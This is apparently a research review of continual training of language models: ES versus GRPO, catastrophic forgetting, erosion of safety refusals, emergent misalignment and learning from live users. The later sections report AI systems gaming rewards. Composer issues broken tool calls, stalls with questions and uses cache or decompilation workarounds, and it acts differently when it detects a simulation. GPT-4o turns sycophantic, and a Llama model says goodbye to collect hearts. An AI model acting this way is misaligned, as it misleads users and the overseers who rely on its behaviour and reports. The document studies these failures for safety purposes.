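Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES implementation with a different version of GRPO and got nearly the opposite result. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of maths problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were three or four points, but on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO reached 37.6% and ES only 15.2%.

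The methods also score similarly in other maths results. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, tested several models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and reported average accuracies of 75.97% for plain ES, 77.72% for PPO and 78.34% for GRPO. They suspected that plain ES settles on weights that score well but would score badly after small changes. Their method moves to slightly worse weights, measures which noise helps there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This raised the average to 78.27% and used about a tenth of GRPO's GPU memory, though it needs two rounds of evaluation per update. In March 2026 Qiu and colleagues described ES as competitive with reinforcement learning on maths, a more modest claim than their Countdown result. ES's large advantage on Countdown may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

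Accuracy on a single attempt also hides a difference between the methods. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave ES and GRPO equal computing power and measured both Pass@1, the chance that one answer is correct, and Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 is. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored as follows on that task:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
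|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7% | 98.1% |
| GRPO | 84.7% | 96.4% |
| ES | 81.6% | 97.9% |

GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model no longer solved a few that it had previously solved only occasionally. Across three models and six tasks, GRPO scored below the untrained model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on a few kinds of answer, while ES leaves more variety. Ba and colleagues report that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) found the same pattern. However, some of the tests are multiple choice, where 32 varied guesses will usually include the right one, so part of ES's lead there may reflect variety more than ability. That variety could also preserve rare harmful answers, which Pass@32 doesn't measure.

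### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. "Red" therefore scored well for "Name one primary color", but any other three-character string would have scored just as well. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols when the KL penalty was weak or absent, and a stronger penalty stopped this. Models trained with ES never did this, even without a penalty, and their rewards were at least as high.

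One possible reason is that ES optimises the average reward across many copies of the model, each with noise added to its weights. A cheat that works only with one exact setting of the weights fails in most of the copies, so it adds little to the average. GRPO can begin reinforcing a cheat that appears only once in its samples. This argument doesn't apply to cheats that work in all the copies, such as returning an empty list to pass a sorting test. With one task, one model and four runs per setting, the experiment is too small to show that ES resists reward hacking in general.

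### Why learning one task damages another

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, and the score on a new task doesn't measure performance on the old ones. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 1. It does the old task correctly if w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the new task correctly if w₁ = 3. Gradient training on the new task raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The sum is now 4, so the model has forgotten the old task.

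The model could do both tasks, because w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would satisfy both conditions. But w₂ has no effect on the new task's score, so that score gives no reason to change w₂.

ES also causes a different kind of damage, because it adds noise to w₂ as well. Since w₂ doesn't affect the new task's score, nothing corrects the noise and the weight drifts. This hurts performance on the old task even if the new task needs no change to w₁. The drift would be harmless if the old task didn't use w₂ either. How much a model forgets under ES therefore depends on how sensitive its old abilities are to weights that don't affect the new score.

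A common remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training so that w₂ affects the score again. *MSSR* (2026) calls replay particularly practical for language models. Some alternatives require a reliable estimate of how much each of billions of weights matters, and others add storage or complicate deployment. Replay directly protects only the abilities for which the developer has kept examples.

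### How much the models forgot

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and tested the checkpoints on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. ES nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates. Further training brought almost no gain, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had.

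Hoy and colleagues tested forgetting over a sequence of tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, maths, chemistry and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. With 300 updates per task, ES clearly reduced performance on the earlier tasks. Stopping after 100 updates avoided most of this loss but somewhat lowered accuracy on each new task, especially chemistry.

Some forgetting remained. Averaged over three runs, ES scored 74.5% on Countdown just after learning it and 64.9% at the end of the sequence, while GRPO's score rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. Backward transfer, the average change on earlier tasks, comes to −4.2 points for ES and +2.5 for GRPO. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, the figures are −7.0 and +2.7.

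Small gaps in these results deserve little weight, because the same untrained Qwen model averaged 61.4% on maths in the ES runs and 66.2% in the GRPO runs. The final Countdown score under ES also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of almost nine points.

Hoy and colleagues also measured two general abilities they had not trained. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a length limit.

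| | Before training | After four tasks, ES | After four tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% (−3.7) | 78.3% (+0.8) |
| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% (+2.2) | 78.4% (−1.3) |

The MMLU result is the more convincing of the two. That test has 14,042 questions, so the standard error from the choice of questions is only about 0.4 points, and ES reduced the number of correct answers by roughly 520. IFEval has 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the changes there could be due to chance.

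### The random walk

Hoy and colleagues explain ES's long movements as a random walk. If a weight has no effect on the score, the noise added to it is unrelated to the score. Each update then changes that weight by α times an average of N random numbers, where α is the learning rate and N the number of noisy copies. The variance of this change is α²/N. Variances add up over T updates and d weights, so the typical distance from the starting point is

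√(α²dT/N)

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about 4.02 billion weights. After 100 updates, the formula gives √(0.00075² × 4.02 billion × 100 / 30), or about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. The match holds for the rest of the sequence:

| Updates | Predicted distance, ES | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO at the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
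| 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula has no constants to fit to the data, and it does not depend on the tasks. Nearly all of the movement under ES was therefore unrelated to learning them.

ES can still learn because useful movement adds up while random movement partly cancels. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) independently derived a similar split. In its simplest case, each update moves the model a distance of α in the direction that raises the score and about α√(d/N) sideways. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, these distances are 0.00075 and 8.7. If the useful direction stays the same for 100 updates, the useful movement grows 100-fold to 0.075, while the sideways movement grows only tenfold to 87. The sideways movement is still far larger, but it hardly affects the score.

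This also explains why stopping early helped. The formula predicts a distance of about 301 after four tasks with 300 updates each, compared with 174 with 100 updates each. Hoy and colleagues picture performance on the old tasks as a broad plateau around the original weights, which falls away once the model moves too far in any direction. In the simple model, a developer can halve the sideways movement for the same progress by using four times as many noisy copies, or by taking four times as many steps of a quarter the size. Both options take four times as many evaluations.

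Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sudoku and Countdown. Early in training, some of the 30 noisy copies scored better than the current model. Later, all 30 scored worse, but the model built from them kept improving. With billions of weights, every noise vector has almost the same length, so moving that far from the current model lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Standardising the scores removes this shared drop and leaves the differences between directions. Averaging then produces a much shorter step, about one-eleventh of the distance to each copy with their settings. If the drop grows with the square of the distance, it is only about 1/120 as large for the updated model.

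Less noise produced some copies that beat the current model, but training then made less progress because the differences between copies were too small to measure reliably. This is a serious problem for using ES on live users, because in the later stages of training, everyone who received a noisy copy would get a worse model than the current one.

### Distance is a poor measure of forgetting

Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to how far ES moves the weights and how many it changes. GRPO barely moved about 95% of the weights, while ES changed nearly all of them. Later evidence suggests this explanation is too simple.

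In Ba and colleagues' experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other abilities. Average Pass@1 on five tasks outside the GSM8K training changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 points under ES, depending on the model, and by between +0.7 and +2.3 points under GRPO. Ba and colleagues suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted to its training set of only 200 examples. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing quite different experiments. One of Ba and colleagues' models, Qwen2.5-7B, also did not improve under ES on the task it was trained on (Pass@1 fell from 91.8% to 91.0%), so it is less impressive that it forgot little.

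After ES training, they also reset the weights that had changed least to their original values. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable even with most of the changed weights reset, more than 90% in some models. This fits the random-walk account, since most of the changes weren't contributing to the task. Developers might be able to remove much of the drift this way before releasing an update.

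GRPO may change so few weights partly because of rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced the pattern to bfloat16, a compact number format widely used for training. Near 0.02, bfloat16 can store values only in steps of about 0.00012, so a much smaller change to a weight of that size is rounded away. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the model performed just as well, but the changes were no longer limited to a small number of weights.

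### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that predicts forgetting better than distance. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used GRPO without a KL penalty for some models and supervised fine-tuning for others, with dozens of settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The gap was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

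The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can compute it without any data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model is able to do.

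Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because it trains on the model's own outputs. In the toy task, the network is given a picture of a digit, and any label of the same parity is correct. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, it answers 2 with probability 0.5, 4 with probability 0.1 and 7, which is wrong, with probability 0.4. Training on its own correct answers removes the 7 and keeps the ratio of 2 to 4 the same, so their probabilities rise to 0.833 and 0.167. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats.

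Supervised examples might instead label every such picture 4. The network then has to move all its probability to an answer it originally gave 10% of the time, and the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Both policies are always right, but the second is much further from the original.

No policy that is always right can do better than 0.51 nats here. If Q is the old policy and Q′ is the version that keeps only its correct answers in proportion, then any always-correct policy P satisfies

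KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖Q′) − ln 0.6

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when P equals Q′. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under idealised assumptions, policy gradients converge to the closest policy of this kind that the model can represent. (Their best predictor of forgetting puts the old policy first in the KL formula, but the order used here did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.)

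GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do, and that might have been why it forgot less. To check, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and another that uses both good and bad answers from outside sources. The first retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while the second forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning, so the difference came from the source of the answers.

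In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs. Supervised training on these labels did best of all, causing less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which only tends towards the same solution. Nobody can calculate such labels for an open-ended language task. A practical substitute is to train on the outputs of a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. This method matched reinforcement learning's balance between learning and forgetting.

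Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test ES, and their rule may not apply to it. During the BoolQ stage of Hoy and colleagues' sequence, ES changed the model's BoolQ outputs by a median of 0.10 nats, compared with 0.24 for GRPO. By their rule, ES should have caused less forgetting, but in that stage the MMLU score fell by 0.8 points under ES and rose by 0.3 under GRPO.

This is probably because random drift changes outputs on tasks that the new-task measurement doesn't cover. Training on maths, for example, changed the chemistry outputs by a median of 0.31 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. GRPO sometimes caused large changes too. In one of its three runs, training on chemistry moved the BoolQ outputs by 4.4 nats, against a median of 0.04. A developer who checked only the task being trained, or only a typical run, would have missed that change.

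### Why the studies disagree

The studies that compare ES with GRPO differ in most of the things that could affect the result:

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training data | Resources given to each method | Check on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.5–8 billion | 200 examples for Countdown | Same number of graded answers | KL divergence from the original model |
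| Abdi and colleagues | 1–1.5 billion | 200 examples per task | Similar number of updates | HellaSwag |
| Hoy and colleagues | 3–4 billion | 200 examples per task | ES had 3.7 times GRPO's computing power | Earlier tasks, MMLU, IFEval |
| Ba and colleagues | 1.5–7 billion | GSM8K twice, or a larger maths set once | Equal computing power | Four or five other tasks |

Tuning also matters. Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used one setting for ES throughout, which should have favoured reinforcement learning. Even so, their best reinforcement learning result on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 55.1% to 57.5% when the revised paper added stronger baselines. Abdi and colleagues used one setting per method for both models, so ES's 15.2% on Countdown may simply reflect a setting that didn't suit Llama-3.2-1B.

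The ratios of distances aren't directly comparable across studies either. ES moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO in one study, about 90 times as far in another and about 40 times as far in a third. Given ES's settings, the random-walk formula predicts how far it moves the weights, but GRPO's distance depends on its own learning rate and number of steps. The ratio therefore partly reflects the learning rate and number of steps each team chose for GRPO.

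The findings on forgetting conflict less than the paper titles suggest. ES drifts a long way in every study that measured distance. The drift did visible harm when training continued after performance on the new task had stopped improving, or when several tasks followed one another. It did little harm in Ba and colleagues' shorter training on larger datasets. The long sequence of tasks is the more relevant case for a product that keeps updating.

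Using the two methods in sequence can also produce effects that testing each one alone would not predict. Ba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a fixed number of updates split between ES and GRPO, then tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. ES alone raised Pass@32 from 90.4% to 95.5%, and GRPO alone lowered it to 88.4%. ES followed by GRPO lowered it to 79.3%, while the reverse order raised it to 92.9%.

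The language models in these experiments have at most eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their rule holds at that larger scale. The runs are also short. Abdi and colleagues' run lasted 500 updates, which a product that updated every two hours would pass in six weeks. The tests of forgetting mostly cover knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction-following. TruthfulQA, one of Shenfeld and colleagues' six language benchmarks, is the closest to a safety test, and it checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A model could keep its scores on all six and still become more likely to help with a dangerous request.

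## How updates can undo safety training

Before release, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually by showing them examples of good refusals or by rewarding refusals. This training changes the same parameters that hold the model's other abilities, so later updates can undo it. Feedback from everyday use also rarely involves refusals. If a coding assistant learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, almost none of its training data will contain a request for malware, so the assistant could stop refusing such requests without any effect on its reward.

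### Why refusals are easy to lose

Safety training seems to make a fairly small change to a model. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier research which found that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, but it can still produce the harmful content. An update that makes it more likely to start answering instead of refusing may therefore be enough to bring that content back. Guo and colleagues also found that, in each layer they trained, about eight directions of change in the weights accounted for 90% of the effect on safety examples.

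*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that models lose refusals abruptly, citing experiments in which Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost many of theirs within five training steps on ordinary instruction data. The loss should be slow and smooth if updates affected these few directions only by chance. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the internal refusal signals of Llama 3.1 8B while training it on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated these signals less and less, and the signals themselves changed. The paper concludes that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain the loss of refusals.

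### A single round of fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured this effect and tested six remedies from research on continual learning. They first trained three models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B) on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on solving school maths problems, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, or programming in Python. Finally, they sent the models harmful requests and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests that got an unsafe answer.

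After Llama 2 was fine-tuned on harmless data, attacks on it succeeded 66.0% of the time when the data was maths, 46.4% when it was programming and 6.2% when it was film reviews. The film reviews may have weakened safety training less because the model only had to produce a short label, so it got little practice at complying at length. When harmful examples made up 10% of the data, the rates rose to 76.7%, 86.9% and 78.3%.

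The remedies varied widely. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 after maths training:

| Method | How it protects refusals | Harmless data | 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8% | – |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from safety training and maths training | 16.0% | – |
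| LwF | Keeps the model's internal response to maths problems close to the old model's | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 16.6% |
| DER | Replays stored safety examples and keeps the outputs close to the old model's | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Refresh | Replays stored safety examples, with a short unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | – |

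DER needed only 250 stored examples, and with 50 its attack success rate on the partly harmful data was still just 3.5%. But it lowered maths accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0% on the harmless data. After training on the partly harmful data, it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. LwF refused only 3.0% of these requests, but its attack success rate jumped to 55.6% when the share of harmful examples rose to 20%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

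These results come from one round of fine-tuning after safety training, so they are only indirect evidence about a product that updates hundreds of times. The models also learned from ready-made examples. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting than this kind of fine-tuning, so the danger may be smaller for products such as Tab than these results suggest.

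Training for longer on the same data weakens safety further. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a harmful dataset, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through the data. Maths and programming data had a similar but milder effect. The existing defences it tested slowed the rise but did not stop it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

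Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful in ways that have little to do with refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without any comment or warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting a hitman to someone fed up with her husband. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice, compared with none of the original model's. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

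Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The affected models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. Stopping training early did not look like a reliable fix, because misalignment kept rising while the model was still improving at its training task.

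Researchers still disagree about how surprising this is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the original model's internal response to each test question with its response to the training data. In all 12 settings, fine-tuning affected questions more when the two responses were more similar, so developers might be able to predict some of the damage before they train. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misaligned answers when a question asked for a reply in the format of the training data.

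The percentages are hard to compare across experiments because they depend on the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the score that counts as misaligned, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

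These are again one-off fine-tuning experiments, and most used deliberately bad data. Domingues and colleagues note that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment through reward hacking, including in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for real products. This is the closest link to continual updating, and it means that a product that learns to cheat for its reward might acquire other bad behaviour too.

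### Repeated updates

Guo and colleagues came closer to continual updating by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on five harmless subjects in turn and testing its safety after each. Their safety score is the average of the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
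| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor, the paper's own method, steers updates away from the directions that matter most for safety. Safety scores still fell by about two points per subject. At that rate, they would fall by about 40 points over 20 subjects, though nobody has tested a sequence that long.

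Ordinary fine-tuning on the first three subjects more than halved the safety score, but the MMLU score for general knowledge fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The size of the fall in safety calls for some caution. Refusals make up a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33 points. For the score to fall by 66.5 points, truthfulness and bias must also have become much worse, a surprisingly severe effect for training on harmless subjects.

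A product that keeps updating may also generate much of its own training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves and coined the term "misevolution" for harmful side effects of the process. They tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming tasks and earns a reward for solving them. The tasks contained nothing openly harmful.

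All four models became less safe. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 points. The smallest drop amounts to 18 requests and could be chance, but safety also fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points on a test with over 21,000 requests. Two of the models specialised in programming, and their refusal rates for malicious code requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. In a separate run of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

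This is more direct evidence about continual updating than the fine-tuning experiments provide, because the models learned from rewards for their own answers over many steps. It suggests that learning from a model's own outputs does not fully protect refusals, even if it reduces forgetting in general. But these models weren't very safe to begin with. The 7B base model, for example, responded safely to only 64% of the HarmBench requests before it trained itself.

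*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from MIT, tested a model that writes its own updates. The system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it and fine-tunes on them. It had learned through reinforcement learning which kinds of notes worked best. After a single update, the model answered 47.0% of questions about a passage correctly without the passage in front of it, up from 32.7% before. The researchers then gave it eight passages in a row and retested it on the earlier ones after every update. Its recall declined gradually but never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) extends SEAL by checking each update before the model accepts it.

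The SEAL experiment measured recall of passages, so it provides little evidence about refusals. Gong and colleagues warn against equating forgetting with a loss of safety, since a model can forget a skill without becoming less safe. They list as an open question whether safety protections survive long sequences of varied updates.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. One cause is "dead" units. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If an update pushes the sum below zero for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so training can no longer change it. Weights may also grow so large that an update of the usual size hardly affects the network's behavior.

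Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two new kinds of picture. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because each test covered the task the network had just learned. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of the least useful units so that they can learn again. Lyle and colleagues, also in 2024, found that the problem has several independent causes. They got good results by combining two standard techniques, one that rescales the signals inside a network and one that pulls its weights towards zero.

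Loss of plasticity matters for safety because an affected network might need far more training to learn a safety correction, or might never learn it fully. This is an inference, since Dohare and colleagues did not test safety training. Their networks were also far smaller than today's language models, and it is unclear how many product updates a large model could take before it lost plasticity too.

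The remedies could also undo safety training. If a coding assistant receives only ordinary requests for months, the units that help it refuse harmful requests may look useless. Resetting those units could remove the refusals.

### Repairing faults and the risk of staying frozen

Updates can also make a system safer. Guo and colleagues tested their model on 200 harmful requests after training it on each subject. If its refusal rate had dropped by more than 5% from the original, they gave it 200 extra training steps that included safety examples. They did this after 3 of 15 rounds of training, and it recovered 2.7 points. Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model whose safe responses on HarmBench had fallen from 256 out of 400 to 238. The number rose to 251, which they describe as a partial recovery, although the remaining gap of five requests could easily be chance. Developers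 can only plan repairs like these for losses they have noticed, and in both studies the researchers had already measured the loss.

A frozen system can become unsafe as the world around it changes. If attackers hide malicious code in a software package that was safe when a coding assistant was trained, a frozen assistant will go on recommending it. Once users find a wording that gets past a model's refusals, it will keep working until somebody intervenes. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) starts from the premise that deployed models need continuous adaptation, but warns that each round of fine-tuning puts their safety at risk. The premise is plausible, but the experiments described here measured only the harm from updating, so they can't show whether leaving a model unchanged would have been safer.

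Developers can handle some new dangers without changing the weights, for example by blocking a malicious package or adding a warning to the model's instructions. But letting a system build up its own memory carries a similar risk to updating its weights. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, a written summary of strategies from its past coding work. With its weights unchanged, the model went from refusing 99.4% of requests for malicious code to refusing 54.4%. Telling it to treat the summary only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

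The dangers of freezing a system give developers a good reason to be able to change it quickly, but less reason to update it after every interaction, because they can often fix a known fault in a separate release that they test first.

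## What goes wrong when a system learns from live users

An update can weaken refusals even when the feedback behind it is accurate, and feedback from live users is often misleading. The score may reward something other than what users need, the system may change the user behaviour it learns from, and some users may give false feedback on purpose. Cursor's programming agent, Composer, which can be updated several times a day, is a well-documented example of a flawed score.

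### Composer's reward hacks

In each five-hour training cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant regressions.

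In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and they are reported without sample sizes or error margins. Part of Composer's reward also comes from its edits, so a test that counts surviving edits may miss some of the same problems as the reward.

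The first reward hack involved tool calls, which Composer makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward.

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets 0. On a task where it succeeds 90% of the time, a real attempt averages 0.8. Training therefore favours broken calls only on hard tasks, where they look like ordinary mistakes. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, a real attempt is better even on the harder task, because it averages −0.6. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

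The second hack was harder to fix. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because asking one is the right response to an ambiguous request. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

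Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need their work done, so they notice when it isn't, and each attempted hack effectively serves as a bug report.

Cursor's experience with simulated training supports part of this argument. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a program's missing feature. Once, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find these workarounds. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulation, and tries tricks there that it doesn't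 use in production.

However, Jackson and colleagues don't report that user complaints exposed either of the live hacks, and Cursor's own monitoring caught the second. Their argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. Programmers can often find out within an hour whether an edit works, but people who ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

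Live training is also less efficient. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for Composer's training, explains in the same podcast that a simulation can try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, as GRPO does, but a live request produces only one attempt. Cassano says a model has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

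### When users approve of the wrong thing

The clearest counterexample to Cursor's argument is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

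OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

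Before the update's release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive response.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

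Real users helped expose the fault, as Cursor's argument predicts, but only after the full release, which the same kind of feedback had supported. A product on Composer's five-hour cycle could have gone through about a dozen more updates between that Friday and Sunday night, all trained on reactions to a sycophantic model. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

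Meta measured what happens as a model gives more weight to users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama 3 to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict the reaction, and used its prediction as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

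| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye to people who were still talking, sometimes in every message. It also received the most hearts, so live user feedback didn't expose this reward hack. Han and colleagues found it by examining the responses. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

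The 28% rise, from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,280, is too large to be chance. But more than 99.8% of responses received no heart in either version, so the score is weak evidence of what most users thought.

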